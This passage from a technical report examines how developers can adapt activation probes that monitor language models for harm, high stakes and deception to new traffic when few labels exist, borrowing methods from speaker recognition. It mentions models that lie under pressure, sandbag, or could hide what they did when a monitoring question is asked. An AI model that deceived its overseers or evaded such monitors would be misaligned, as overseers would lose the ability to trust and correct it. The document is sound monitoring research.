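With 1,000 source texts and 20 target texts, γ = 1 gives the target texts only 2% of the total weight, while γ = 50 gives the two datasets equal weight.

The two-coordinate example with swapped variances shows how much the weight on the target data matters. The within-class variances are 1 and 16 in the source and 16 and 1 in the target, and the mean difference is (2, 2) in both. The frozen discriminant has an AUROC of 0.65 on the target. Pooling with γ = 1 gives variances of 1.3 and 15.7, which leaves the AUROC at 0.65. With γ = 50, both variances are 8.5 and the AUROC is 0.75. Giving the target 90% of the weight raises it to 0.91. But in thousands of dimensions, a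 covariance estimated from 20 texts would be far too noisy to be given that much weight.

Pooling can also train the probe to detect which dataset a text came from instead of the concept. If half the source texts are harmful but nearly all the labelled target texts are, perhaps because they came from incident reports, the probe learns to treat anything typical of target texts as a sign of harm. The developer can prevent this by weighting the texts so that both datasets have the same share of positives.

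If the target's average activation differs from the source's by a vector m, and the target has a share q of the total weight, pooling the two datasets adds q(1 − q)mmᵀ to the within-class covariance. The probe then gives less weight to the direction of m, which helps if the probe has to work on both kinds of text but may discard useful signal if it only has to work on the target. Subtracting each dataset's own average before pooling removes the extra term, provided that both datasets have the same share of positives.

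Language models can supply some of the new labels. McKenzie and colleagues also tried training on samples from the deployment data, and they consider labels from GPT-4o or similar models good enough for this purpose.

### Starting from the old weights

A developer who has the old probe but not its training data can continue training it on the target labels. For a logistic probe, each text i changes the weights by a multiple of

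(yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, pᵢ is the probability the probe currently assigns to harm, and hᵢ is the activation. The total change is therefore a weighted sum of the labelled activations. With 20 texts, it is confined to at most 20 directions, and the old weights survive in all the others.

The developer should switch off the usual penalty on the size of the weights, because it would gradually erase the old probe. Training must also stop early, because the weights would otherwise keep growing.

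A more controlled version adds a penalty on the distance from the source weights w_S:

(total loss on target texts) + λ‖w − w_S‖².

A large λ keeps the frozen probe, and a small λ lets the new labels dominate. With squared errors and no constant term, the solution is

w = w_S + (HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹H(y − Hᵀw_S).

The columns of H are the labelled activations, and y holds the labels as numbers on the same scale as the old scores. The last bracket contains the old probe's errors. The method uses the new labels to fit a small regression that predicts these errors, then adds its weights to the old probe's. If the old probe's scores already match the labels, the weights don't change.

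Both methods assume that the old probe's direction is roughly right. If the old probe ranks target texts in reverse, staying close to its weights makes the new probe worse, so the developer should first determine whether the direction needs to be flipped.

Speaker-recognition engineers face a similar choice when they adapt the neural network that produces the embeddings. *SE/BN Adapter* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2024) compared retraining all 8 million of the network's parameters with training an adapter that has 88,300, about 1% as many. The comparison used up to five recordings per speaker from four kinds of Chinese audio: entertainment, interviews, live broadcasts and singing. The table gives the equal error rate (%), averaged over the four kinds.

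| Speakers | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.43 | 6.05 | 5.59 |
| 100 | 7.84 | 6.45 | 6.17 |
| 200 | 7.78 | 5.65 | 5.68 |
| 400 | 7.95 | 5.57 | 5.88 |

Changing fewer parameters seems to help when there are few speakers, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The tests with 50 speakers used 1,087 recordings. At these error rates, the fine-tuned network wrongly rejected 66 of them, five more than the adapted one. The test speakers were also the training speakers. Fine-tuning's advantage with plenty of data is clearer. With all the available recordings, from 480 to 1,167 speakers per kind of audio, the fine-tuned network had the lower error rate on all four kinds. The researchers also report that fine-tuning on little data required tedious adjustment of the learning rate, while the adapters trained stably.

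A linear probe with 4,097 parameters is far smaller than either option. The closest equivalent of an adapter would be a correction restricted to a few directions, and continued training on a few texts produces one automatically.

### Interpolating covariances

A developer can also combine the statistics instead of the data:

Σ = αΣ_T + (1 − α)Σ_S,

where Σ_S and Σ_T are the source and target covariances and α is between 0 and 1. This requires only the stored source covariance, not the texts behind it. If the two datasets have the same average, or the developer has centred each of them, it gives the same covariance as weighted pooling.

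The method comes from speaker recognition. *Supervised domain adaptation for I-vector based speaker recognition* (Garcia-Romero and McCree, 2014) compared four ways of adapting PLDA with labelled target recordings and found that all four performed about equally well. Adapting the between-speaker and within-speaker matrices brought the largest gains, and retraining the earlier parts of the system on target data was not crucial.

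One of their methods also adds α(1 − α)(μ_T − μ_S)(μ_T − μ_S)ᵀ to the between-speaker matrix, where μ_S and μ_T are the average embeddings of the two datasets. This treats the shift between datasets as a difference between speakers. For a probe, a shift that affects harmful and harmless texts alike is noise, so the same term should go in the within-class covariance, as it does in pooling.

Wang and colleagues tested interpolation with α = 0.5 in two studies, using 13,451 labelled target recordings from only 188 speakers. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for ordinary PLDA.

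| PLDA model | SRE'18, 2020 study | SRE'18, 2023 study | SRE'19, 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 4.38 | 6.18 | 4.53 |
| Target only | 4.15 | 4.52 | 4.04 |
| CORAL+, no target labels | 3.95 | 4.31 | 3.34 |
| Source and target interpolated | 3.58 | 3.85 | 3.12 |

The interpolated model made 14 to 23% fewer errors than the target-only model, even though half of it came from the source model, which was worse on its own. The source data covers thousands of speakers, but under different conditions from the target data, which covers few speakers. Replacing the source matrices with their CORAL+ versions before interpolating lowered the 2023 error rates further, to 3.68% and 2.90%. Labelled and unlabelled target data can therefore each help reduce errors.

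### Choosing the weight

Studies differ on how carefully α must be chosen. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for I-Vector Speaker Recognition*, Garcia-Romero, McCree and colleagues (2014) write that performance changes little near the best value, but Wang and colleagues (2020) warn that a badly chosen weight can cause serious damage. Both can be true if error changes little near the best weight and rises steeply towards the extremes. In the 2023 study, varying the weight from 0 to 1 moved a combined measure of misses and false accepts between 0.223 and 0.333 on average. Letting the source variances grow but not shrink below the target's, as in CORAL+, narrowed the range to between 0.224 and 0.268, so a poor choice of weight did less harm and the best result barely changed.

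The weight should also depend on the amount of target data. Han and colleagues derive a formula that does this for PLDA's between-speaker covariance:

Φ = (νΦ₀ + KΦ_K) / (ν + K).

Here Φ_K is the estimate from K speakers, Φ₀ is a prior guess, and ν is the number of speakers the guess counts as. With ν = 100, the data get 9% of the weight with 10 speakers and 67% with 200. Han and colleagues used a simple standard matrix as Φ₀, not one from another domain. The error rate fell from 4.02% to 3.91% on one test and from 0.89% to 0.81% on another. These gains are small, but the models were trained on about 6,300 and 254 speakers, so the formula had little noise to remove in the first case.

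### Simpler matrices and fewer dimensions

Without a useful source covariance, a developer can mix the sample covariance S with a simple matrix:

Σ = (1 − ρ)S + ρτI,

where τ is the average variance per coordinate and ρ is between 0 and 1. This is the same remedy as adding λ to the diagonal, with ρ = λ/(λ + τ). The best probes of Sadeghi and Becker, with λ close to τ, therefore used a mixture of about half and half. They had at least a thousand labelled texts, so a developer with 50 should expect to need a larger ρ.

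The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates how noisy S is from the sample and sets ρ accordingly. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses it for a probe that distinguishes human text from text written by a language model. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) shrinks the covariance towards its diagonal, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and weakens the correlations between coordinates. With either method, the developer should subtract each class's average and then estimate one covariance from all the texts together. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) notes that separate estimates for each class fail with two examples per class.

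Shrinkage matters only when labels are scarce. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) trained discriminants to detect whether a model answered trivia questions correctly. With 280 to 600 training examples per coordinate, shrinkage barely changed the results.

Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting anything. Wang and colleagues cut their voice embeddings from 512 coordinates to 150, which reduced the number of covariance entries from 131,328 to 11,325. A probe developer could project activations onto the directions in which the source texts vary most, but the target's signal may lie in other directions.

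Bhandari and colleagues measured this risk on Gemma-2-2B, with a small neural network as the probe. They trained it on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and tested it on two others, HaluEval and PopQA. Keeping 256 of 2,304 directions lowered the AUROC by at most 0.015 on any of the three. With 64 directions, the AUROC fell by 0.012 on HaluEval, but on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it fell from 0.65 to 0.58. With 16, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA's test questions, but on PopQA it was indistinguishable from chance. You therefore can't tell from test results on the source how many directions are safe to drop. Including unlabelled target texts when choosing the directions should reduce the risk.

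A developer can instead keep the coordinates whose averages differ most between the classes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes this method and notes that dividing each difference by the coordinate's typical size would make the selection more robust. With few labels, the selection is noisy because some of the largest differences will be due to chance.

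### Back to the mean difference

As labels get scarcer, the developer can afford fewer covariance entries. A full matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 8.4 million, a diagonal one has 4,096, and one with the same variance in every direction has a single entry. This last matrix is the result of shrinking with ρ = 1. The discriminant is then

w = (τI)⁻¹Δμ = Δμ/τ,

which is the mean difference again, apart from its scale. Reducing dimensions first leads to the same place. If there are still too few labels for a covariance among the remaining dimensions, the developer has to simplify that matrix too, and ends up with the mean difference within them.

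*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* includes a close relative of the mean difference. It scores a text by

cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀),

the cosine similarity of its activation to the average positive example minus its similarity to the average negative one. This equals h·(μ₁/‖μ₁‖ − μ₀/‖μ₀‖)/‖h‖, so it is a mean difference in which both averages and the activation have length 1. It requires no covariance either.

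The plain mean difference ignores the covariance and can be a poor probe, as it was for Sadeghi and Becker in Gemma. A developer who can label only a few target texts can still estimate the covariance from the labelled source texts or from unlabelled target texts. Unlabelled texts are enough because the total covariance gives the same probe direction as the within-class covariance. The new labels are then needed only to improve the estimate of the mean difference.

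Results from Bhandari and colleagues suggest that keeping the source covariance often helps. They trained probes on TriviaQA in three models and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA without target labels. The discriminant, which uses this covariance, scored higher than the mean difference in four of the six tests, for example 0.70 to 0.62 for Gemma on HaluEval. The mean difference scored higher in both tests on Qwen2.5-3B, by 0.67 to 0.64 and 0.67 to 0.60. A few target labels could help a developer choose between the two methods.

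The mean difference can also combine old and new data:

Δμ = αΔμ_T + (1 − α)Δμ_S.

Suppose the developer has rescaled the activations so that they vary equally, with variance 1, in k independent directions. With n labelled target texts in each class, the expected squared error of the new mean difference is 2k/n. If the old mean difference is a distance δ from the true one in the target, the expected squared error of the combination is smallest when

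α = n / (n + 2k/δ²).

This has the same form as Han and colleagues' formula, with the old data counting as 2k/δ² target texts per class. For k = 100 and δ = 1.5, that is 89 texts, so the new estimate should get a weight of 5% with 5 target texts per class, 36% with 50 and 85% with 500.

Combining the old and new mean differences can give a better probe than using either alone. Suppose the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.93, and the old mean difference differs from the true one by an error δ at a right angle to it. With 50 target texts per class, the old mean difference gives an AUROC of about 0.88, the new one 0.85 and the combination 0.90. Because δ is unknown in practice, the developer has to choose the mixing weight α by cross-validation on the target labels or make a cautious guess.

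### Speaker recognition with very few speakers

Peng and colleagues tested how far simpler matrices can reduce the need for labelled speakers. They trained PLDA on recordings from a varied Chinese collection, CN-Celeb, and tested it on interviews. They compared four treatments of the between-speaker covariance G estimated from the data:

- Ordinary PLDA uses G as it is.
- Diagonal PLDA sets all correlations between coordinates to zero.
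- Interpolated PLDA uses ⅓G + ⅔I.
- Sparse PLDA looks for an inverse covariance B with many zero entries by minimising ‖B − G⁻¹‖² + λ‖B‖₁, where ‖B‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries.

They also included an unsupervised Bayesian version that estimates which recordings belong to the same speaker. The table gives equal error rates in per cent, averaged over five random choices of speakers.

| Speakers | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
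|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.77 | 15.12 | 11.46 | 10.34 | 9.27 | 8.28 |
| Diagonal | 10.95 | 9.91 | 9.73 | 9.47 | 9.29 | 9.09 |
| Interpolated | 14.20 | 12.39 | 10.25 | 9.45 | 8.49 | 7.56 |
| Sparse | 9.10 | 8.55 | 8.35 | 8.27 | 8.14 | 8.08 |
| Unsupervised | 10.21 | 10.15 | 10.14 | 10.13 | 10.10 | 10.14 |

Sparse PLDA did slightly better with 10 speakers than ordinary PLDA did with 100. With 10 speakers, ordinary PLDA had twice the error rate of the unsupervised version, so using labels with a poor method can be worse than not using them. The unsupervised version's error rate stayed near 10% however much data it had. Garcia-Romero and colleagues saw a similar limit when they inferred speaker labels by clustering. Their error rate stopped falling at about 1,000 speakers because the clustering still relied on the source model. Adaptation with true labels kept improving up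 to 3,790 speakers.

Interpolated PLDA was the best method at 200 speakers but a poor one at 10. Its fixed weight is a likely reason, since G gets a third of the total weight whether it comes from 10 speakers or 200. A weight that grows with the number of speakers, as in the formula of Han and colleagues, might have worked well at both sizes. Diagonal PLDA was a safe choice at 10 speakers but the worst of the labelled methods at 200, because it can't learn correlations however much data it gets.

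Even the smallest sets, with ten speakers, probably held over a thousand labelled recordings, because the collection averages 139 per speaker. The within-speaker covariance was therefore much better estimated than the between-speaker covariance, and Peng and colleagues found it best to leave the within-speaker matrix unchanged. With all 800 training speakers and all kinds of audio, interpolating only the between-speaker matrix gave an error rate of 9.44%, compared with 10.25% for ordinary PLDA and 11.93% for interpolating both matrices.

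None of these versions used the source PLDA model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a source covariance would have been a better starting point than the identity matrix. It is still good evidence for simplifying a matrix when data are scarce.

### Labels that all come from one place

The variety of the labelled data can matter more than its quantity. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Speaker Verification Domain Adaptation With Inadequate In-Domain Data*, Borgström, Singer and colleagues adapted PLDA with three versions of the same telephone collection of about 3,800 speakers: one with only two recordings per speaker, one with all the calls from each speaker's main phone number (about 24,000), and one with everything (about 36,000).

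| Equal error rate (%) | Two recordings per speaker | One phone number per speaker | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6.41 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Re-centring and whitening only | 5.25 | 5.17 | 5.20 |
| Interpolated covariances | 3.18 | 5.51 | 2.54 |
| Bayesian, with speaker labels | 2.74 | 5.47 | 2.40 |
| Bayesian, without speaker labels | 2.92 | 3.07 | 2.96 |

Interpolation treats the average of a speaker's recordings as that speaker's true voice. With only two recordings, half of the within-speaker variance remains in this average and inflates the between-speaker matrix. In *Bayesian adaptation of PLDA based speaker recognition*, Villalba and Lleida (2012) proposed a Bayesian method for domains with scarce data. It allows for the uncertainty in the average and did better than interpolation.

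Neither method worked when all of a speaker's calls came from a single phone number, a problem Shon and colleagues also met. Training on the labels then leads the model to treat the phone's distortion as part of the speaker's voice, and each further call reinforces the mistake. Using the labels gave a slightly higher error rate than re-centring and whitening alone. The version without labels avoids this mistake by treating every recording as a different speaker, and it lowered the error rate to 3.07%.

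A probe developer can make the same mistake by labelling 50 harmful texts from one customer, or 50 turns from five conversations. Fifty texts from 50 unrelated conversations take about as much work to label, and they have much less in common apart from the concept the probe is meant to detect.

### Which methods suit probes

Interpolation should also work for probes, because the algebra is the same and the method needs neither the old texts nor much computation. But PLDA needs labels to estimate its two target covariances separately, whereas a probe's few labels are better used to estimate the mean difference. Wang and colleagues gave half the weight to target covariances estimated from 13,451 recordings. Giving that much weight to a covariance estimated from 50 labelled texts would probably add more noise than information.

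The success of sparse PLDA is less likely to carry over to language-model activations. Peng and colleagues argue that the coordinates of modern voice embeddings are nearly independent, so a matrix with few non-zero entries is a good approximation. The coordinates of language-model activations can be strongly correlated, as they were in the data of Ying and colleagues. Setting most of these correlations to zero would discard information that unlabelled texts can provide. If a developer wants a diagonal covariance, it makes more sense to first rotate the activations so that their main directions of variation become the coordinates.

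Probe researchers do not yet appear to have compared these three methods on the same target data: interpolating the means, interpolating the covariances, and penalising distance from the source weights. A developer can compare them by cross-validation on the labelled target texts, with the frozen probe as another candidate. With very few labels, this comparison is noisy, so a method that changes the old probe only slightly is safer unless the frozen probe is clearly failing.

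## How many labelled target examples are needed

Results vary widely between studies. In one, 32 labelled target examples removed about a third of a probe's ranking errors. In another, ten labels made the probe slightly worse and 50 improved it only a little. The results differ mainly because of how good the old probe was, how strongly the target's activations encode the concept, and how much weight the researchers gave the new labels.

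### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts. They then took four outside collections (chatbot conversations, medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues and tool-calling records) and drew small labelled samples, half of them high-stakes. Starting from the synthetic-data probe, they continued training for 20 passes through the sample. In a post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues give the average AUROC:

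| Labelled target examples | 0 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.94 | Above 0.97 |

The share of misranked pairs therefore fell from 9% to 6% and then to below 3%. With 256 labels, the probe also outperformed prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself to classify the conversations.

Probes trained first on synthetic data and then on the target sample did far better than probes trained only on the target sample when that sample was small, and they were still ahead at 256 labels. Training on both datasets at once worked slightly less well than training on one after the other. However, the researchers counted each target text only five times in the joint training, so 32 texts made up 2% of the data and 256 made up 14%. A heavier weight might have closed the gap.

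GPT-4o labelled the texts by rating the stakes of each from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded uncertain ratings and those from 4 to 7. They report that human annotators agreed with the remaining labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. The labels are therefore reasonable, but the AUROCs describe performance on clear cases, and real traffic also contains doubtful ones.

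Building a balanced sample can also require labelling many more texts than the sample contains. If 1% of traffic is high-stakes, a developer would have to label about 1,600 random texts to find the 16 positives for a balanced set of 32. Labelling texts that the old probe flags can shorten the search. If the probe catches 43% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, about 30% of the flagged texts would be positives, so the developer would need to label about 53 of them to find 16. But these would all be positives that the probe already catches, so the developer also has to label some texts with lower scores to learn about the ones it misses.

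### Wrong answers in Gemma-3

Labelled target examples helped much less in Jafar and colleagues' experiments. For each of nine medical collections, they trained a probe on the other eight plus a few labelled questions from the target collection. They used all 2,560 coordinates and averaged the results over five random draws.

| Labelled target questions | 0 | 1–10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
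| AUROC | 0.619 | 0.604–0.615 | 0.627 | 0.641 |

Their best probe on 250 coordinates had reached 0.689 without any target labels.

The weighting probably explains why one to ten labels did harm. Jafar and colleagues weighted the target questions to count as much in total as the whole source dataset, which held about 2,600 training questions. A single target question therefore counted as much as 2,600 source questions, and each question in a set of 50 counted as much as 52. Some target samples may also have contained only one class. In two of the collections, the model answered about 6% of test questions wrongly, and at that rate a random sample of ten questions includes no wrong answers more than half the time.

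Much of the disappointing average at 50 labels comes from one collection, iCliniq, whose test set contains only eight wrong answers. It lost 0.13 compared with the standard pooled probes, while the other eight collections gained an average of 0.032. The standard pooled probes averaged 0.627 because they also trained on the validation questions.

More labels alone would probably not have helped much either. Probes trained on about 420 labelled questions from the target collection averaged 0.637, no better than the adapted probes with 50 labels. The main problem was again fitting too many weights. Jafar and colleagues did not test whether 50 labels would improve a 250-coordinate probe, which would be a fairer test of how much labels help.

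On reading comprehension, the AUROC was 0.763 without target labels and 0.772, 0.780 and 0.783 with 10, 20 and 50 labels. The last three figures come from averaging the scores of five probes, each trained on a different draw of labelled examples, so they used more labels than the stated budget. Selecting 250 coordinates without target labels again did better, at 0.807.

### A few positives and many negatives

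A developer may have three confirmed cases of deception but thousands of harmless conversations. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested whether the extra negative examples help.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tests probes on two tasks. One is detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B. The other is MASK, a benchmark that first asks Llama-3.3-70B a neutral question to find out what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. For each number of positives, the paper compares new probes trained with an equal number of negatives to new probes trained with all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). It reports the average benefit of the extra negatives for the five best of 13 probe designs.

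| Test | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty under pressure | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty under pressure | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

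The sampling error of the mean difference explains both the gain and its disappearance. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the squared error is proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₀.

Five examples of each class give 0.4, and five positives with 1,750 negatives give 0.2. Adding even unlimited negatives to a balanced set can at most halve the error, which doubling both classes would also do. In the earlier example, where activations vary equally in 100 independent directions and the best possible AUROC is 0.93, the extra negatives raise the AUROC of a mean-difference probe with five positives from 0.67 to 0.73, about the same gain as in the experiments. With 100 positives, they raise it only from 0.885 to 0.904.

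Negatives are very easy to get, because a developer can treat random traffic as harmless. If 1% of it is harmful, the estimated mean difference becomes 1% shorter but keeps its direction. However, the text-message results suggest that thousands of negatives from one kind of text may not help on another, even though they describe the first kind very precisely. A developer should therefore take the negatives from the traffic that the probe will monitor.

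### Generating more positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to expand sets of one to ten real spam emails, prompting it with all the existing examples to generate up to five new ones at a time. Adding one generated email for each real one raised the AUROC of the five best probe designs by an average of 0.026 and their recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Across all 13 designs, tripling the set with generated emails worked best.

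Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold reduced performance, especially when there were very few real examples. The probes probably learned the generator's style. If all generated emails differ from real spam by the same stylistic shift, doubling the set moves the average of the positive class by half of that shift, while a tenfold expansion moves it by 90%. The probes that compare a text with the two class averages lost the most performance, which is consistent with this explanation. Ordinary linear probes gained moderately, and their gains tapered off at the highest ratios.

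The researchers read the generated emails and found that some were very similar, although their script had rejected exact duplicates. Spam is also a familiar concept that GPT-4o-mini can easily imitate. A generator might write less varied or less accurate examples of an unusual kind of deception, so even doubling the set is less certain to help.

### New probes trained on 90 to 900 examples

Other studies train probes on the target from scratch. They show how quickly a signal becomes detectable as labels are added, but not how many labels a developer needs to adapt an existing probe.

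Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model will fail a task unless it can use a tool, such as a calculator or a search function. They got the labels by making each model attempt every task without tools. The tasks came from 15 environments, and they tested the probes on 2,250 new tasks from the same environments. The table summarises the AUROCs for six Qwen and Llama models.

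| Labelled tasks | 90 | 225 | 450 | 675 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of six models | 0.813 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.894 |
| Average | 0.854 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.930 | 0.936 |
| Highest of six models | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.957 |

Going from 90 to 225 labels improved the probes more than going from 225 to 900. The probes had far more weights than labels, because their input joined the activations of all layers into one vector of 59,392 to 663,552 numbers, but strong regularisation kept them from overfitting.

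Sun and colleagues also compared a frozen probe with newly trained ones on six collections of factual questions, using Qwen3-4B. The frozen probe was trained on the 900 tasks above, and each new probe was trained on 250 labelled questions from one collection, or about 60 for the smallest.

| Collection | Frozen probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.731 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.798 |
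| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Bamboogle | 0.675 | 0.802 |
| MuSiQue | 0.695 | 0.640 |
| Average | 0.739 | 0.771 |

A probe trained on 250 labelled target examples had only a small average advantage over a probe that had seen none, and it did worse on MuSiQue. Nearly every MuSiQue question requires a search, so the 250 examples probably included few that don't. The gain was largest on Bamboogle, but its test set has only 63 questions. The researchers did not try combining the old and new data, which might have beaten both probes.

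Checkervarty provides similar curves for real labelled conversations and Gemma-3-27B. With 80 target examples, AUROC was below its value at the largest training size by 0.02 for harmful replies, 0.06 for high-stakes situations and 0.18 for instruction following, the most varied of the three. The high-stakes conversations came from the same four collections that McKenzie and colleagues used. With 32 labels, their adapted probe was already within about 0.03 or 0.04 of its AUROC with 256. The two studies used different models and designs, but the comparison suggests that a good source probe can save a developer dozens of labels.

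### Asking the model a question before probing it

When labels are scarce, a developer can also make the signal easier for a probe to find by asking the model about the text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, placed a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after each text and probed the prompt's last token. To answer, the model must collect the relevant information at that token, so the probe has less to learn from labels.

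Tillman and Mossing tested this on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks, which were detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Probes with the question outperformed ordinary last-token probes, and the gap was widest when there were few labelled positives. The question also helped or made no difference when they trained on English texts and tested on other languages, or trained on single messages and tested on conversations.

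The model's own answer is a useful baseline because it needs no labels. Tillman and Mossing measured it by comparing the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No". This baseline was often hard for probes to beat with little training data, but with enough labels they could do better, and for wrong factual answers they did much better. Putting 1 to 32 labelled examples into the prompt did not improve the model's answers, and for harassment and violence, more examples tended to make them worse.

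Adding the question takes more compute, because the model has to process the text again with the question after it. Several monitors can share most of this computation if the question comes at the end. The question also changes the activations, so an old probe may not work on them as is. A developer who still has the source texts can run them with the question and retrain the source probe before adding target labels. Tillman and Mossing point out that in monitoring for deception, the question itself might prompt a deceptive model to hide what it has done.

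### Larger models

Larger models may need fewer positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models of increasing size, starting at 0.6 billion parameters. The larger models usually gave better probes for the same number of positives, especially when there were only one to ten, though on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion-parameter one.

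Model size had a less clear effect in the tool-use results. With 90 labels, AUROC rose from 0.813 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.894 for Qwen3-4B, but was 0.882 for Qwen3-14B and 0.887 for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.3-70B was barely ahead of Llama-3.1-8B with 90 labels (0.826 versus 0.823), though its lead grew to 0.023 with 225. Checkervarty found that probes could not learn instruction following from synthetic data on Llama-3.2-1B, but could on larger models. For a developer already using a large model, switching to a larger one may not reduce the number of labels needed.

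### Why the results differ

The table compares the conditions behind these results. Signal strength is the AUROC with plentiful target labels, or with the largest number the researchers used.

| Task | AUROC before target labels | Signal strength | Coordinates | Positives among the labels | Fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | Above 0.97 | 8,192 | 50% | Continued from the source probe |
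| Wrong medical answers, Gemma-3-4B | 0.619 | 0.637 | 2,560 | About 6–72% | Refitted on both datasets, with equal total weight |
| Wrong reading answers, Gemma-3-4B | 0.763 | 0.759 | 2,560 | About 8–55% | As above, averaged over five probes |
| Need for a tool, six models | No source probe | 0.894–0.957 | 59,392–663,552 | Depends on the model | New probe, strong regularisation |
| Three concepts, Gemma-3-27B | No source probe | About 0.98 | 5,376 | 50% | New probe, early stopping |
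| Spam, Gemma-2-9B | No source probe | Easy concept | 3,584 | 0.06–50% | New probes |
| Honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | No source probe | Not established | 8,192 | 0.3–50% | New probes |

High-stakes probes with 8,192 coordinates improved with 32 labels, while medical probes with fewer coordinates gained little from 50, so the number of coordinates does not explain the disagreement. Regularisation and a good starting point can keep a probe from using most of its coordinates freely. The number of directions in which activations actually vary matters more, and it can be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

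Signal strength has a large effect. Suppose activations vary equally, with variance 1, in k independent directions, and the best probe separates the class averages by d standard deviations. A new mean-difference probe then needs about

n = 2k f² / (d²(1 − f²))

labels per class to reach a share f of that separation. With k = 100 and f = 0.8, it needs 42 per class if the best possible AUROC is 0.98, and it reaches 0.95. If the best possible AUROC is only 0.69, it needs about 720 per class to reach 0.65. The same 50 labels can therefore be nearly enough for one concept and almost useless for another.

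Starting from a good probe further reduces the number of labelled target examples needed, provided that training doesn't let a few labels override it. The high-stakes study adjusted a working probe gradually, whereas the medical study refitted the probe and gave as little as one example half of the total training weight. No one has tried both methods on the same data, so their effect can't yet be separated from that of the signal.

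Published budgets can also leave out some of the labels used. Checkervarty's budget of 80, for example, does not include the labelled conversations that determined when training stopped. Tyagi and Heimersheim avoided this by fixing their settings in advance. All the curves also average over several random draws, whereas a developer who labels one small sample may get an unlucky one.

### Ranges for planning

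These ranges cover only labels for training. Testing the adapted probe requires separate ones.

| Labelled target texts | What a developer can expect | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 in total | No reliable improvement in ranking | Weak: one model, with extreme weights on the new labels |
| 1–10 positives, with hundreds of negatives | About 0.05 more AUROC than a new probe trained on a balanced set | Moderate: two tasks, but little or no benefit on a new kind of text |
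| About 30, half of them positive | About a third fewer misranked pairs, if the old probe already works well | Moderate: four collections, but one concept and one model |
| 80–100 | A new probe within 0.02–0.11 of its AUROC with several hundred labels, or 0.18 for a very varied concept | Moderate: two studies and seven models |
| 200–300 | Most of the available gain when the signal is strong | Firmest: high-stakes probes and tool-use probes on six models |
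| 500 or more | Further gains for varied concepts, and uncertain gains for weak signals | Weak: few curves go this far |

These ranges are least certain for deception. Only the MASK curve comes from an experiment in which the model states something it does not believe, and that experiment started without a source probe. Natarajan and colleagues found that different kinds of deception call for different probes, so the MASK curve can't represent the other kinds. Results on simple true and false statements may also be a poor guide. Checkervarty cites a 2024 study in which truthfulness probes did as well with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, but a direction that separates true from false statements can miss sycophantic lies almost entirely.

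Nobody appears to have measured yet how the number of labelled examples affects the performance of an old probe adapted to sandbagging, concealed insider trading, sycophancy or falsification by AI agents. The possible gain is large. On sandbagging, the frozen roleplay probe of Yoo and Skapars had an AUROC 0.26 below that of a probe trained on target data. Researchers could measure how many labels it takes to close this gap by adapting the frozen probe to progressively larger samples of labelled sandbagging responses.

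## Setting the alarm threshold and checking the adapted probe

The label budgets above are based on gains in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Before using the adapted probe as an alarm, a developer also has to measure its false-positive rate and recall on target data.

### Why a good ranking can give a bad alarm

In the two-coordinate example, raising every score by about one standard deviation increased the false-positive rate from 1% to 9% and left the AUROC unchanged. If the scores are normally distributed, lowering them by the same amount reduces the rate from 1% to 0.04%, but the probe also misses more harmful texts. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 25%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.1%.

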